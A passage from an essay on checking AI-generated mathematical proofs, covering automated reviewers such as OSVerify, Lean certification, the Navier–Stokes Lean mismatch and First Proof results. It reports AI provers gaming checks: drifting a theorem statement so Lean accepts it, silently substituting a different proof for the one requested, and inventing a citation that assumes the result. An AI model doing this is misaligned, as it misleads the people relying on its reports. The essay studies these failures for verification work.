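In a separate mode for harder problems, another agent reads the reviewers' complaints and decides whether to ask for a new proof with the same plan, a change to the plan, or a completely new plan. The agent has to judge whether an approach is worth keeping, which is part of what the expert did in the cases described earlier.

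Of 214 drafts that QED reviewed with GPT-5.5, it passed 17, and the experts accepted all 17. Without QED's review, a person would have had to read all 214 drafts to find them. That is an excellent result for this view, but 17 is a small sample. Even if the 17 were independent, a reviewer whose accepted proofs were wrong 16% of the time would still pass 17 correct proofs in a row about 5% of the time. They probably weren't all independent, because QED solved only five of the 18 projects. Nobody reports how many of the 197 rejected drafts were correct, which matters because a reviewer can reach perfect precision by rejecting everything that looks even slightly doubtful.

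### OSVerify and one-sided review

OSVerify is meant to control how many correct proofs a reviewer discards. Nie and colleagues start from the observation that accuracy is a poor measure when correct proofs are rare. If one draft in a hundred is correct, a reviewer that rejects every draft is 99% accurate but useless, because it discards every correct proof.

They therefore limit the share of correct proofs that the reviewer may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, the reviewer should reject as many flawed proofs as possible. They call this *one-sided* verification because the limit applies to only one of the two kinds of mistake.

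The approach puts a price on expert review. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, r the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct drafts that it rejects. For each correct proof that reaches the expert, the average number of drafts the expert has to read is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

The 1 in the formula counts the correct proof, and the rest counts the flawed drafts that come with it. If one draft in ten is correct and nobody filters them, the expert reads ten drafts for every correct proof. If an automated reviewer rejects 58% of the flawed drafts and 5% of the correct ones, the expert reads about five.

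#### Proposing errors and validating them

OSVerify's error proposer first examines the whole proof, then splits the text in two and splits each part again. With the usual settings, it examines up to seven overlapping pieces. It has access to the full proof each time, because a step can look unjustified when its justification is on another page. For each suspected error, the proposer must identify the passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure damages the conclusion. It is designed to propose at least one real, fatal error for as many flawed proofs as possible, even if it also makes many false objections.

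A second agent, the validator, then judges each proposed error separately. OSVerify runs the validator 16 times per error and counts how often it answers "substantial" rather than "minor" or "not real". The highest count determines the score of the whole proof, because one fatal error is enough to invalidate it. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof. A lower threshold rejects more flawed proofs but also more correct ones.

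This division makes sense if judging a particular objection is easier than judging an entire proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs by measuring the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The probability was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual objections. But another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which objections were substantial, so the second figure partly measures agreement between models.

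#### Benchmark results

Nie and colleagues used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 has 50 correct and 58 flawed solutions to problems from a university competition. Hard2Verify has 37 correct and 163 flawed answers to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct and 59 flawed proofs of the twenty lemmas that the First Proof mathematicians have released in two batches. They deliberately ran the reviewers on weak models, to imitate reviewing mathematics that is too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably.

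The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

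A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. For the last row, Nie and colleagues trained the validator on proposed errors labeled by whether each one justified rejection. Across their experiments, OSVerify left an average of 46% fewer flawed proofs for a human than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator.

Suppose one draft in ten is correct and automated review rejects 5% of correct drafts. With the FirstProof-Eval figures, the formula above then gives about 7.1 drafts for the expert to read per correct proof after voting, 5.0 after OSVerify and 4.6 with the trained validator. The saving is worthwhile, but more than a third of the flawed research-level proofs still get through.

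The percentages also depend on few correct proofs. FirstProof-Eval has only 35, so rejecting two would exceed 5%. Nie and colleagues picked each threshold on the same proofs they used for scoring, which they couldn't do with a new problem. When they picked the thresholds using 100 other correct Putnam solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed proofs in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 correct ones. With a threshold picked the same way, 16-vote review rejected nothing. This test is more realistic, and OSVerify does well on it, but it covers only competition problems.

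OSVerify reads and writes roughly 187,000 tokens to review one competition solution from Hard2Verify. That is a lot of text for one solution, but it is cheap compared with a day of an expert's time.

#### Cases from research

Outside the benchmarks, Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on research papers. Its developers, including Liu, report all the results in this part.

OSVerify reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. This is good evidence that an automated reviewer can save experts some tedious searching. It doesn't show what share of the mistakes OSVerify found, because nobody knows how many there were.

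The Manin constant is a number attached to an elliptic curve, and a conjecture more than 50 years old predicts that it equals 1 for a suitable choice of curve. Liu and two co-authors had written an AI-assisted proof, and twelve rounds of AI review found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that human readers had also missed, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. The developers' two accounts differ slightly on which models did the twelve rounds, but both include Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so its success probably came more from its method than from a stronger model.

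In another manuscript, on a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis in representation theory, OSVerify twice found errors that other AI reviewers had missed. GPT-6 Pro had drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reviewed it before OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof again. An expert who had trusted the three clean reviews would have spent time on a proof that didn't work.

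OSVerify can also replace the ordinary reviewer inside a proving loop. With Rethlas as the prover, it helped produce proofs of three open statements connected with the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory with other areas, and experts confirmed all three. The same combination reproduced the Manin result without human guidance, while GPT-6 Astra alone had needed many rounds of prompting from mathematicians. The combination probably also used more computing, so better review may not explain the whole difference.

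The accounts of these cases don't include the number of false objections. A report that listed one real error and two false ones would be very useful to an author, but checking fifty false ones to find the real error would use up the time the report was supposed to save.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose half of 200 drafts are correct. An AI reviewer passes 95% of the correct drafts and 30% of the flawed ones, leaving 95 correct and 30 flawed drafts. A draft that passes is therefore correct with probability 95/125, or 76%.

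A second reviewer with the same error rates reads the 125 survivors. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it passes 95% of the 95 correct drafts, or about 90, and 30% of the 30 flawed ones, or 9. The probability that a surviving draft is correct rises to about 91%. The expert has 99 drafts to read instead of 200, but the two reviewers have rejected about ten correct proofs.

If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it passes the same 125 drafts, including the 30 flawed ones, and the probability that a passed draft is correct stays at 76%. More reviewers of this kind would add nothing. The user sees two approvals whether the reviewers share blind spots or not, so the number of approvals is weak evidence of correctness unless the user also knows how alike the reviewers are.

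Real reviewers probably fall in between. If the second reviewer passes 60% of the flawed drafts that fooled the first, and still 95% of the correct ones, the probability is about 83%.

The share of drafts that are correct before review also matters a lot. If only one draft in ten is correct, passing one review raises the probability that a draft is correct to 26%, and passing two independent reviews raises it to 53%. So a draft on a hard research problem could pass two decent, independent reviewers and still be almost as likely to be wrong as right.

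### Shared blind spots

The main objection to this view is that AI reviewers are too alike for their agreement to mean much. They learn from similar text, and several may be copies of the same model. Experiments with OSVerify give direct evidence of this for copies, because additional votes measured the model's judgment more precisely without improving it. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes on whole proofs from 16 to 64, the share of flawed Putnam proofs rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7%, and on FirstProof-Eval it stayed at 35.6%.

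The Manin manuscript suggests that different models can also share blind spots. If twelve independent reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing the error, the chance that all of them would miss it is about one in two million. Either the error was far harder to see than usual, or the reviewers tended to miss the same things. Either way, the twelve clean reviews gave much less assurance than one would expect from so many.

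Supporters of automated review can reply that designers can make reviewers less alike. QED can use models from different companies, and OSVerify has one agent look for errors while another tries to dismiss them. The Manin error also supports this reply, because OSVerify's different procedure found it after further rounds of ordinary review had missed it. But this is only one error, and nobody reports whether OSVerify would find it again on a second run.

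Experts miss errors too. The labels in Hard2Verify came from mathematicians with PhD-level training, who marked 42 solutions as correct in every step. Nie and colleagues re-examined these solutions and found that five were flawed, which a human expert confirmed. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must be parallel strips. This is false for a square that is cut in half horizontally and then has only its lower half cut in two by a vertical line. No three pieces share a corner, but they aren't parallel strips. If experts can pass a claim like that, it makes sense to run an automated search for errors before relying on their judgement.

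This reply works well against the idea that experts should do all the reviewing, but less well against the concern that experts will miss useful failures if they see only the proofs that pass. The limit in one-sided review protects correct proofs, but not flawed proofs that contain a good idea. The draft that Lackenby repaired was invalid by OSVerify's standard, so rejecting it counts as a success. Showing experts the best rejected drafts would reduce this loss, but the system would have to choose them, and an AI reviewer that can find a gap may not be able to predict how easily an expert could fill it.

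Automated review also does little about the length of the proofs that pass. Filtering helps when there are 200 short drafts and most are wrong. It would have helped the Yang–Mills committee much less, because it had a single 1,147-page proof that it already had reason to take seriously.

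## The case for a formal checker inside the loop

The Yang–Mills committee could skip much of the prose proof because a program had already checked a formal version. Supporters of formal checkers want every loop to work this way. The prover would write its proof in a language such as Lean, a program would check every inference, and people would check only whether the statement and its definitions mean what was intended.

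Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, argues that writing Lean code is a nearly ideal job for a capable but error-prone AI system. The system can produce hundreds of thousands of lines of proof that nobody has to read, because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't work. Language models can also look for errors directly, but Garg points out that a proof isn't necessarily correct just because they don't find one.

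### How Lean checks a proof

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A complete proof is one large expression built from such functions. The kernel works out the type of each part and checks that every function receives an argument of the right type. If a function requires a proof of A and the prover supplies a proof of something slightly different, the kernel rejects the whole expression. It accepts the expression if every part fits and the type of the whole is the theorem.

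Checking a formal proof takes few rules, so the checker's kernel can be small. The software around it is much larger, but a mistake there can't get an invalid inference accepted, because the kernel still checks the result.

The flawed pointwise-limit draft shows how this works. In Lean, the claim that f is continuous at x looks roughly like this:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every y with |y − x| < δ, |f(y) − f(x)| < ε.

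In Lean, the prover is given ε and must supply δ before introducing any y. But in the draft, the choice of n depends on y, and δ depends on fₙ. When the prover tries to write this δ in Lean, y has not been introduced yet, so Lean reports an unknown name. Because the claim is false, no rewording will produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

When Lean rejects a proof, its error message gives the place where the check failed and often what Lean expected there and what it found. The language model uses this information to edit the proof and submits it again. How much this helps compared with a fresh attempt is an empirical question.

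An error message can locate a mistake exactly without explaining it. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns Lean's output into comments for undergraduates who don't know the language. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of one. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to verify it, and shows the result in ordinary language next to the student's step. Verified steps appear in green, and the others in yellow with an explanation. The student can also read the system's interpretation of each step, since feedback on a misread step is useless. Guo and colleagues had to guard against silent repairs, in which the translator fixes a flawed argument without the student learning of the flaw.

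Lean is stricter than a human referee because it requires every derivation in full. It rejects errors and gaps, but it also rejects correct arguments whose write-up skips steps. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the mathematics is wrong.

Acceptance by Lean is much stronger evidence, because it establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, as long as the kernel and the software that runs it have no relevant bug. Users also have to rule out two shortcuts. A prover can write "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean treat a missing proof as if it were there, or it can add the hard part as a new axiom. Both are easy to detect because they appear when Lean lists the axioms that a proof depends on.

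### Provable, but not what anyone meant

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example of a statement whose meaning changes when it is translated into Lean. Lean drops the remainder when it divides one natural number by another. If an AI system is meant to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify the number type, Lean may treat the numbers as natural numbers, and the system can end up with the statement 3/2 = 1. This is true for natural-number division and easy to prove, but it isn't the intended statement.

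Mistakes of this kind can be harder to spot in a theorem. The pointwise-limit claim assumes the following about the functions fₙ:

for every y and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

A prover that keeps failing might move one phrase:

for every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every y, |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

Now one N has to work for every y. This is uniform convergence, and under this assumption the limit is continuous. The draft's three-term argument works, and Lean accepts it. The file then contains a correct proof of a standard theorem, but it may carry the name of the false claim the user asked about. In a loop that rewards acceptance, this is a form of statement drift that the checker can't detect.

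Yanahama and Sannai list other ways to lose the meaning, such as leaving out an assumption, adding one, or replacing the goal. They cite an earlier analysis of 150 failed translations in which mismatched definitions were the most common problem. Such mismatches are hard to notice because the theorem can look right even when one of its terms has the wrong definition.

### What people do in these loops

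In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked mathematics students and researchers which parts of the work they wanted to keep. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two-thirds wanted to use AI while keeping creative or strategic control. These answers fit a division of labour in which machines handle the details, although most respondents wanted to do more than check statements.

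Collins and colleagues also had seven people each formalize six written proofs, three with AI tools and three without. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. The tools raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. The tools did not significantly change the time taken, but the interval runs from about 44 minutes saved per problem to 57 minutes lost, so the effect could be large in either direction.

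Five of the seven participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Another, who had little experience with Lean or mathematics, left most of the work to AI and got one problem out of six right. One person is too few to support a conclusion. The study also predates the wide use of AI agents that write and test code by themselves, which have partly replaced the way of working it describes.

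#### EconCSLib

Garg later used AI agents to formalize research papers in economics and computation for a library called EconCSLib. By July 2026 the library contained 20 complete papers, four partial ones and nearly a million lines of Lean code. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance of a $200-a-month subscription.

The agent first extracts the definitions, lemmas and theorems from a paper and graphs their dependencies. It then writes the Lean version, following the paper's proofs as far as possible. The workflow collects the paper's own definitions and theorem statements in one short file without proofs. An AI judge checks whether every statement in the paper appears in the file and is translated correctly. A person can then compare the statements on a dashboard, which records what they have approved.

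The repository includes "skills", which are written instructions for the agent, and the project updates them with lessons from papers it has already formalized. A correction can therefore become a standing instruction for every later paper, whereas in the loops described so far, a reviewer's comment improves one proof.

Fourteen of the 20 papers are Garg's own. He knows what he intended in them, which makes the check on meaning more reliable, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work for other researchers. He wants people to be able to formalize their papers without learning Lean, but acknowledges that the check on translations depends on having contributors who can read Lean.

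The shared library is another weak point because no human has validated it. The agent moves definitions there when they seem useful for other papers. If a theorem in the short file uses a wrong definition from the library, the theorem's meaning is also wrong. Garg describes a separate project, also called EconCSLib, in which human Lean experts write the main definitions. That is slower but avoids the problem.

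#### Lean Atlas

Lean Atlas, Yanahama and Sannai's tool, finds the definitions a person needs to read. It draws a graph of everything a theorem depends on, then removes whatever can't affect the theorem's meaning.

The tool starts from the theorem and keeps everything its statement mentions, then everything those definitions mention, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only in the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked the proof. For a theorem about continuous functions, a person must read the definition of "continuous" and any project definitions inside it, but can skip a lemma about inequalities that only the proof uses. The tool treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib, the large community library of mathematics, as correct.

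How much this saves depends on the project:

| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Main theorem on Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result about a digital signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

The tool works best when most of the material is proof. In the project on digital signatures, which is mostly definitions, it removed only 27% of the items on average. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but didn't measure review time, and five difficult definitions could take longer than fifty easy ones. Still, reading five items instead of 1,963 should save a lot of time.

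By design, the tool doesn't guarantee that the lemmas it removes mean what their names suggest. Someone who wants to use one of those lemmas needs that guarantee, but it isn't needed just to know whether the main theorem is true.

### The Navier–Stokes certificate

The best-known test of a Lean certificate concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Write u for the velocity of the fluid, p for its pressure, ν for its viscosity and f for an outside force. If the fluid is incompressible, the equations are

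∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0.

A famous question is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can, along with a formalization in Lean. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

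The result concerns the *forced* equations, in which the outside force f need not be zero. According to the description of the Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers flows that are periodic in space. Neither theorem settles whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. The official prize problem allows a force in its two breakdown alternatives, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

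#### What Hansen's team found

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published online on 6 October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of OpenAI's written paper with the Lean code and found two estimates that don't match.

One difference between the written version and Lean is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma involves an operator N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. It bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the result of undoing N on a function F, by derivatives of F. The written version uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest result in Lean requires derivatives up to order m + 5.

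The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Undoing N can enlarge wave k by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by about |k|ᵐ. Each bounded derivative of F reduces the wave by a factor of about |k|. With m + 4 derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at distance about r from zero grows only like r, so the sum is finite. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes one more derivative.

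The written estimate is stronger than the one in Lean. This calculation suggests that the written estimate is correct, but the Lean estimate doesn't prove it. The main theorem doesn't need the stronger estimate, since Lean accepted a proof that uses the weaker one.

The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and R the size of a region. Let A measure how steeply w changes in that region, and let B measure how large w is there. Both versions bound the same quantity, which involves the pressure, with C a constant that doesn't depend on R:

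- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)·√B + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

The last terms are equal, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and the paper's other estimates don't remove that dependence. The written proof cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof avoids that theorem by using an extra derivative, which introduces A.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. The AI system receives a correctly translated theorem and a written proof as a guide, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop checks that the accepted proof uses the same argument as the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

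In one small demonstration, GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and was asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was correct.

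The study's conclusions are narrower than some reporting suggests. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. They expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but haven't examined it closely.

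They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in every case. This claim is about the general problem, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to compare with its code. They compared two estimates successfully, although Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each estimate by name, it described the differences in a little over three minutes.

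#### OpenAI's answer

Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. According to Hindustan Times, the company thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but if it is correct, Lean has checked a different proof from the one people are trying to read. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof on the human side (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). OpenAI's repository describes the Lean code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. That is fair for the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume that it includes Lemma 8.6 as written.

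Checking the definitions behind the main theorem wouldn't have revealed either mismatch, because both are in intermediate results that don't affect the theorem's meaning. A list of differences between the paper and the Lean proof would have helped more. For each paper, Garg's agent writes a report of where the Lean proof departs from the original, which assumptions the proof adds and what mistakes the agent found. If OpenAI had published a report like this, readers would have known which parts of the paper Lean had checked.

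### Understanding and coverage

People might not learn much even from a perfectly matched certificate. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have struggled to learn from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford finds it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

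Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had the same experience shortly before. They used language models to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can break down, and verified the proof in Lean. But according to Scientific American, Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable, so the two began working through the proof step by step to write it up properly.

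Certificates may even weaken the incentive to explain proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that people can now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written an explainable version. Once they have credit for the result, they have less reason to spend months making it readable.

A checker also can't help with proofs that nobody has formalized, and more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without any Lean code. Lean's libraries don't yet contain the groundwork for some fields. Of the four papers Garg could formalize only in part, two need results from computational complexity, and the others need more material on random processes and on the convergence of an optimization method.

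Coverage is the easier problem. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing formal proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Now an AI system can formalize a 166-page result in 17 hours, even if it doesn't follow the written proof. *Computational Complexity* notes that Anthropic fully formalized Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026 and that this drew little attention. Many of the remaining library gaps will probably close soon.

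The complaint about understanding is harder to answer, and supporters of formal checking should mostly accept it. The kernel tests whether a theorem follows from the axioms. Someone still has to explain why it is true, which ideas matter and where else they might apply. But a certificate can make that work safer, because a mathematician who spends months studying a difficult result knows in advance that it is true.

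A formal checker catches invalid inferences far more reliably than any other method. When AI reviewers check a long proof piece by piece, as in Danus, small risks of error add up. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step, so this risk doesn't grow with the length of the proof. If a prover had tried to formalize the flawed Manin draft, it would have either got stuck at the invalid step that the AI reviewers missed or found a way around it. The written draft might still have contained the error, but any theorem proved in Lean wouldn't have depended on it.

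## Which errors reviewers catch and which they pass

Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing which proofs are flawed, and in research mathematics it usually takes several experts to find that out. First Proof has come closest to doing this properly. Its organisers collect lemmas that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so provers can't look up the answers, and experts then judge the provers' proofs.

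### First Proof's first batch

The organisers released ten lemmas on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone about a week to prove them. In the organisers' own tests, AI models wrote confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's informal process for trying the problems with an unreleased model. Staff sometimes suggested strategies worth retrying, passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. For some proofs, they also asked the model to expand or clarify its argument after experts had commented. On 14 February the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. By 20 February OpenAI had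 changed its mind about problem 2, concluding that its proof was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

In this case, people who had expert advice accepted a wrong proof. OpenAI doesn't say whether problem 2 was among the proofs it asked the model to expand. A fuller write-up gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also make a wrong argument look more thorough.

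Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model and Google's Aletheia together solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially. It says the failures were hard to spot because the models cited published results as if they were stronger than they are and buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that readers are tempted to think that nobody who knew what the words meant could make such a mistake. Referees of human papers rely on this instinct all the time because an author who uses the technical vocabulary correctly usually understands the subject, but correct vocabulary is much weaker evidence of understanding when the proof comes from an AI.

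### The second batch

The organisers ran the second batch much more strictly. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they ran every system themselves and gave each one 24 hours, with no human help after the start. They tested four systems:

- System A, ProofCouncil, came from a team led from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University. It is a harness, meaning code that makes many calls to existing models, and it mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro.
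- System B, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, also used GPT-5.5 Pro.
- System C was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt for each problem.
- System D, Momus, was a Princeton harness that used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June to referee the results. Two or three of them read each submission without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they were unsure whether a mathematical fault was minor or major, they had to treat it as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then turned the referees' reports into one decision per submission.

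| Problem | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a structure whose symmetries are all computable, but not all definable from one finite set of elements? | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Show that √3 is the limiting length-to-width ratio for a kind of folded Möbius band | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. For which p does a weighted average of random 0s and 1s, each 1 with probability p, reach p with probability at least p? | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
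| 4. Prove a limit on maps between four-dimensional boxes that don't increase areas | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Does a certain randomly disturbed heat equation have at most one long-run equilibrium? | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Show that a lattice built from a weighted tree has a vertex that can't be split in a certain way | None | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Can a space built from pairings of the letters in a word always be shrunk to a point? | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
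| 8. Does an order-reversing symmetry of a matroid extend to a larger ordered set? | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Find what certain coefficients count | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Show that algebras assembled along a graph have a property called proper proximality | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

The editors judged five submissions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to twelve and major revisions to three, and rejected nineteen. If the top two grades count as a pass, System A passed six of its nine submissions, Systems B and C passed five each, and System D passed one. System A has no result for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. System D's developers report that timeouts corrupted its run, so it may be better than its score. System A's proof for problem 5 impressed the referees because it took a different route from the human proof and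 established a stronger intermediate result.

The costs varied far more than the scores. System C's ten answers cost $117, System A's $3,186 and System B's nearly $4,800. The estimate for System D is about $1,000.

#### Mathematical mistakes and poor citation

According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the referees recorded whether a middling grade was due to mathematical mistakes or inadequate citation. Twelve submissions needed minor revisions. In the editors' summaries, missing or faulty references are a main complaint for eight of them, and poor exposition or notation for the other four. None of the twelve summaries describes a mistake that threatens the result.

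A reviewer who cares only about correctness can pass a proof that copies another paper without citing it. Problem 2 is the clearest example. Systems A, B and C all solved it by adapting a recent paper on Möbius bands by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. System A copied parts of the argument almost line by line, including the labels, and never cited the paper. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but System A's proof is still correct.

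Other citation faults do affect correctness. Judging by the editors' summaries, eight of the 22 submissions that failed to pass relied for a decisive step on a source that didn't supply it. For problem 4, System C deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. System C had invented the theorem, which was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove. The harnesses tried to check their own citations, but this didn't prevent such failures. System B's answer to problem 3, for example, relied on a lemma that doesn't seem to be in the sources it cited, and the referees found a counterexample to the lemma.

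Five of the failed submissions were explicitly incomplete. These take up a referee's time but are unlikely to mislead anyone. The dangerous submissions were presented as full proofs but used a reference to conceal the missing part.

### The 722 manuscripts

First Proof's thirty referees had 39 submissions to read, while OpenAI's October release gave mathematicians 722. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, grouped into 372 families. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roughly 45% of the manuscripts came with any Lean code, a figure that can differ slightly because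 it counts manuscripts rather than results.

OpenAI posted the manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated an old citation.

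It isn't clear who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Either OpenAI's own review caught the error a day late, or outsiders caught it after the company's checks had missed it.

The seventeen manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4% of the total. This is at best a lower bound on the share with faults, since nobody could have read them all in a day. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. It also mentioned corrections to other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions, but these may be among the fourteen that OpenAI revised. If there are few later corrections, the remaining proofs may be good, or few people may have read them closely.

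Few people seem to have checked the proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven of them relevant and one verified in Lean. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. I think it makes sense for reviewers to start with those, though they make up more than half of the collection.

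### An AI reviewer that expands every step

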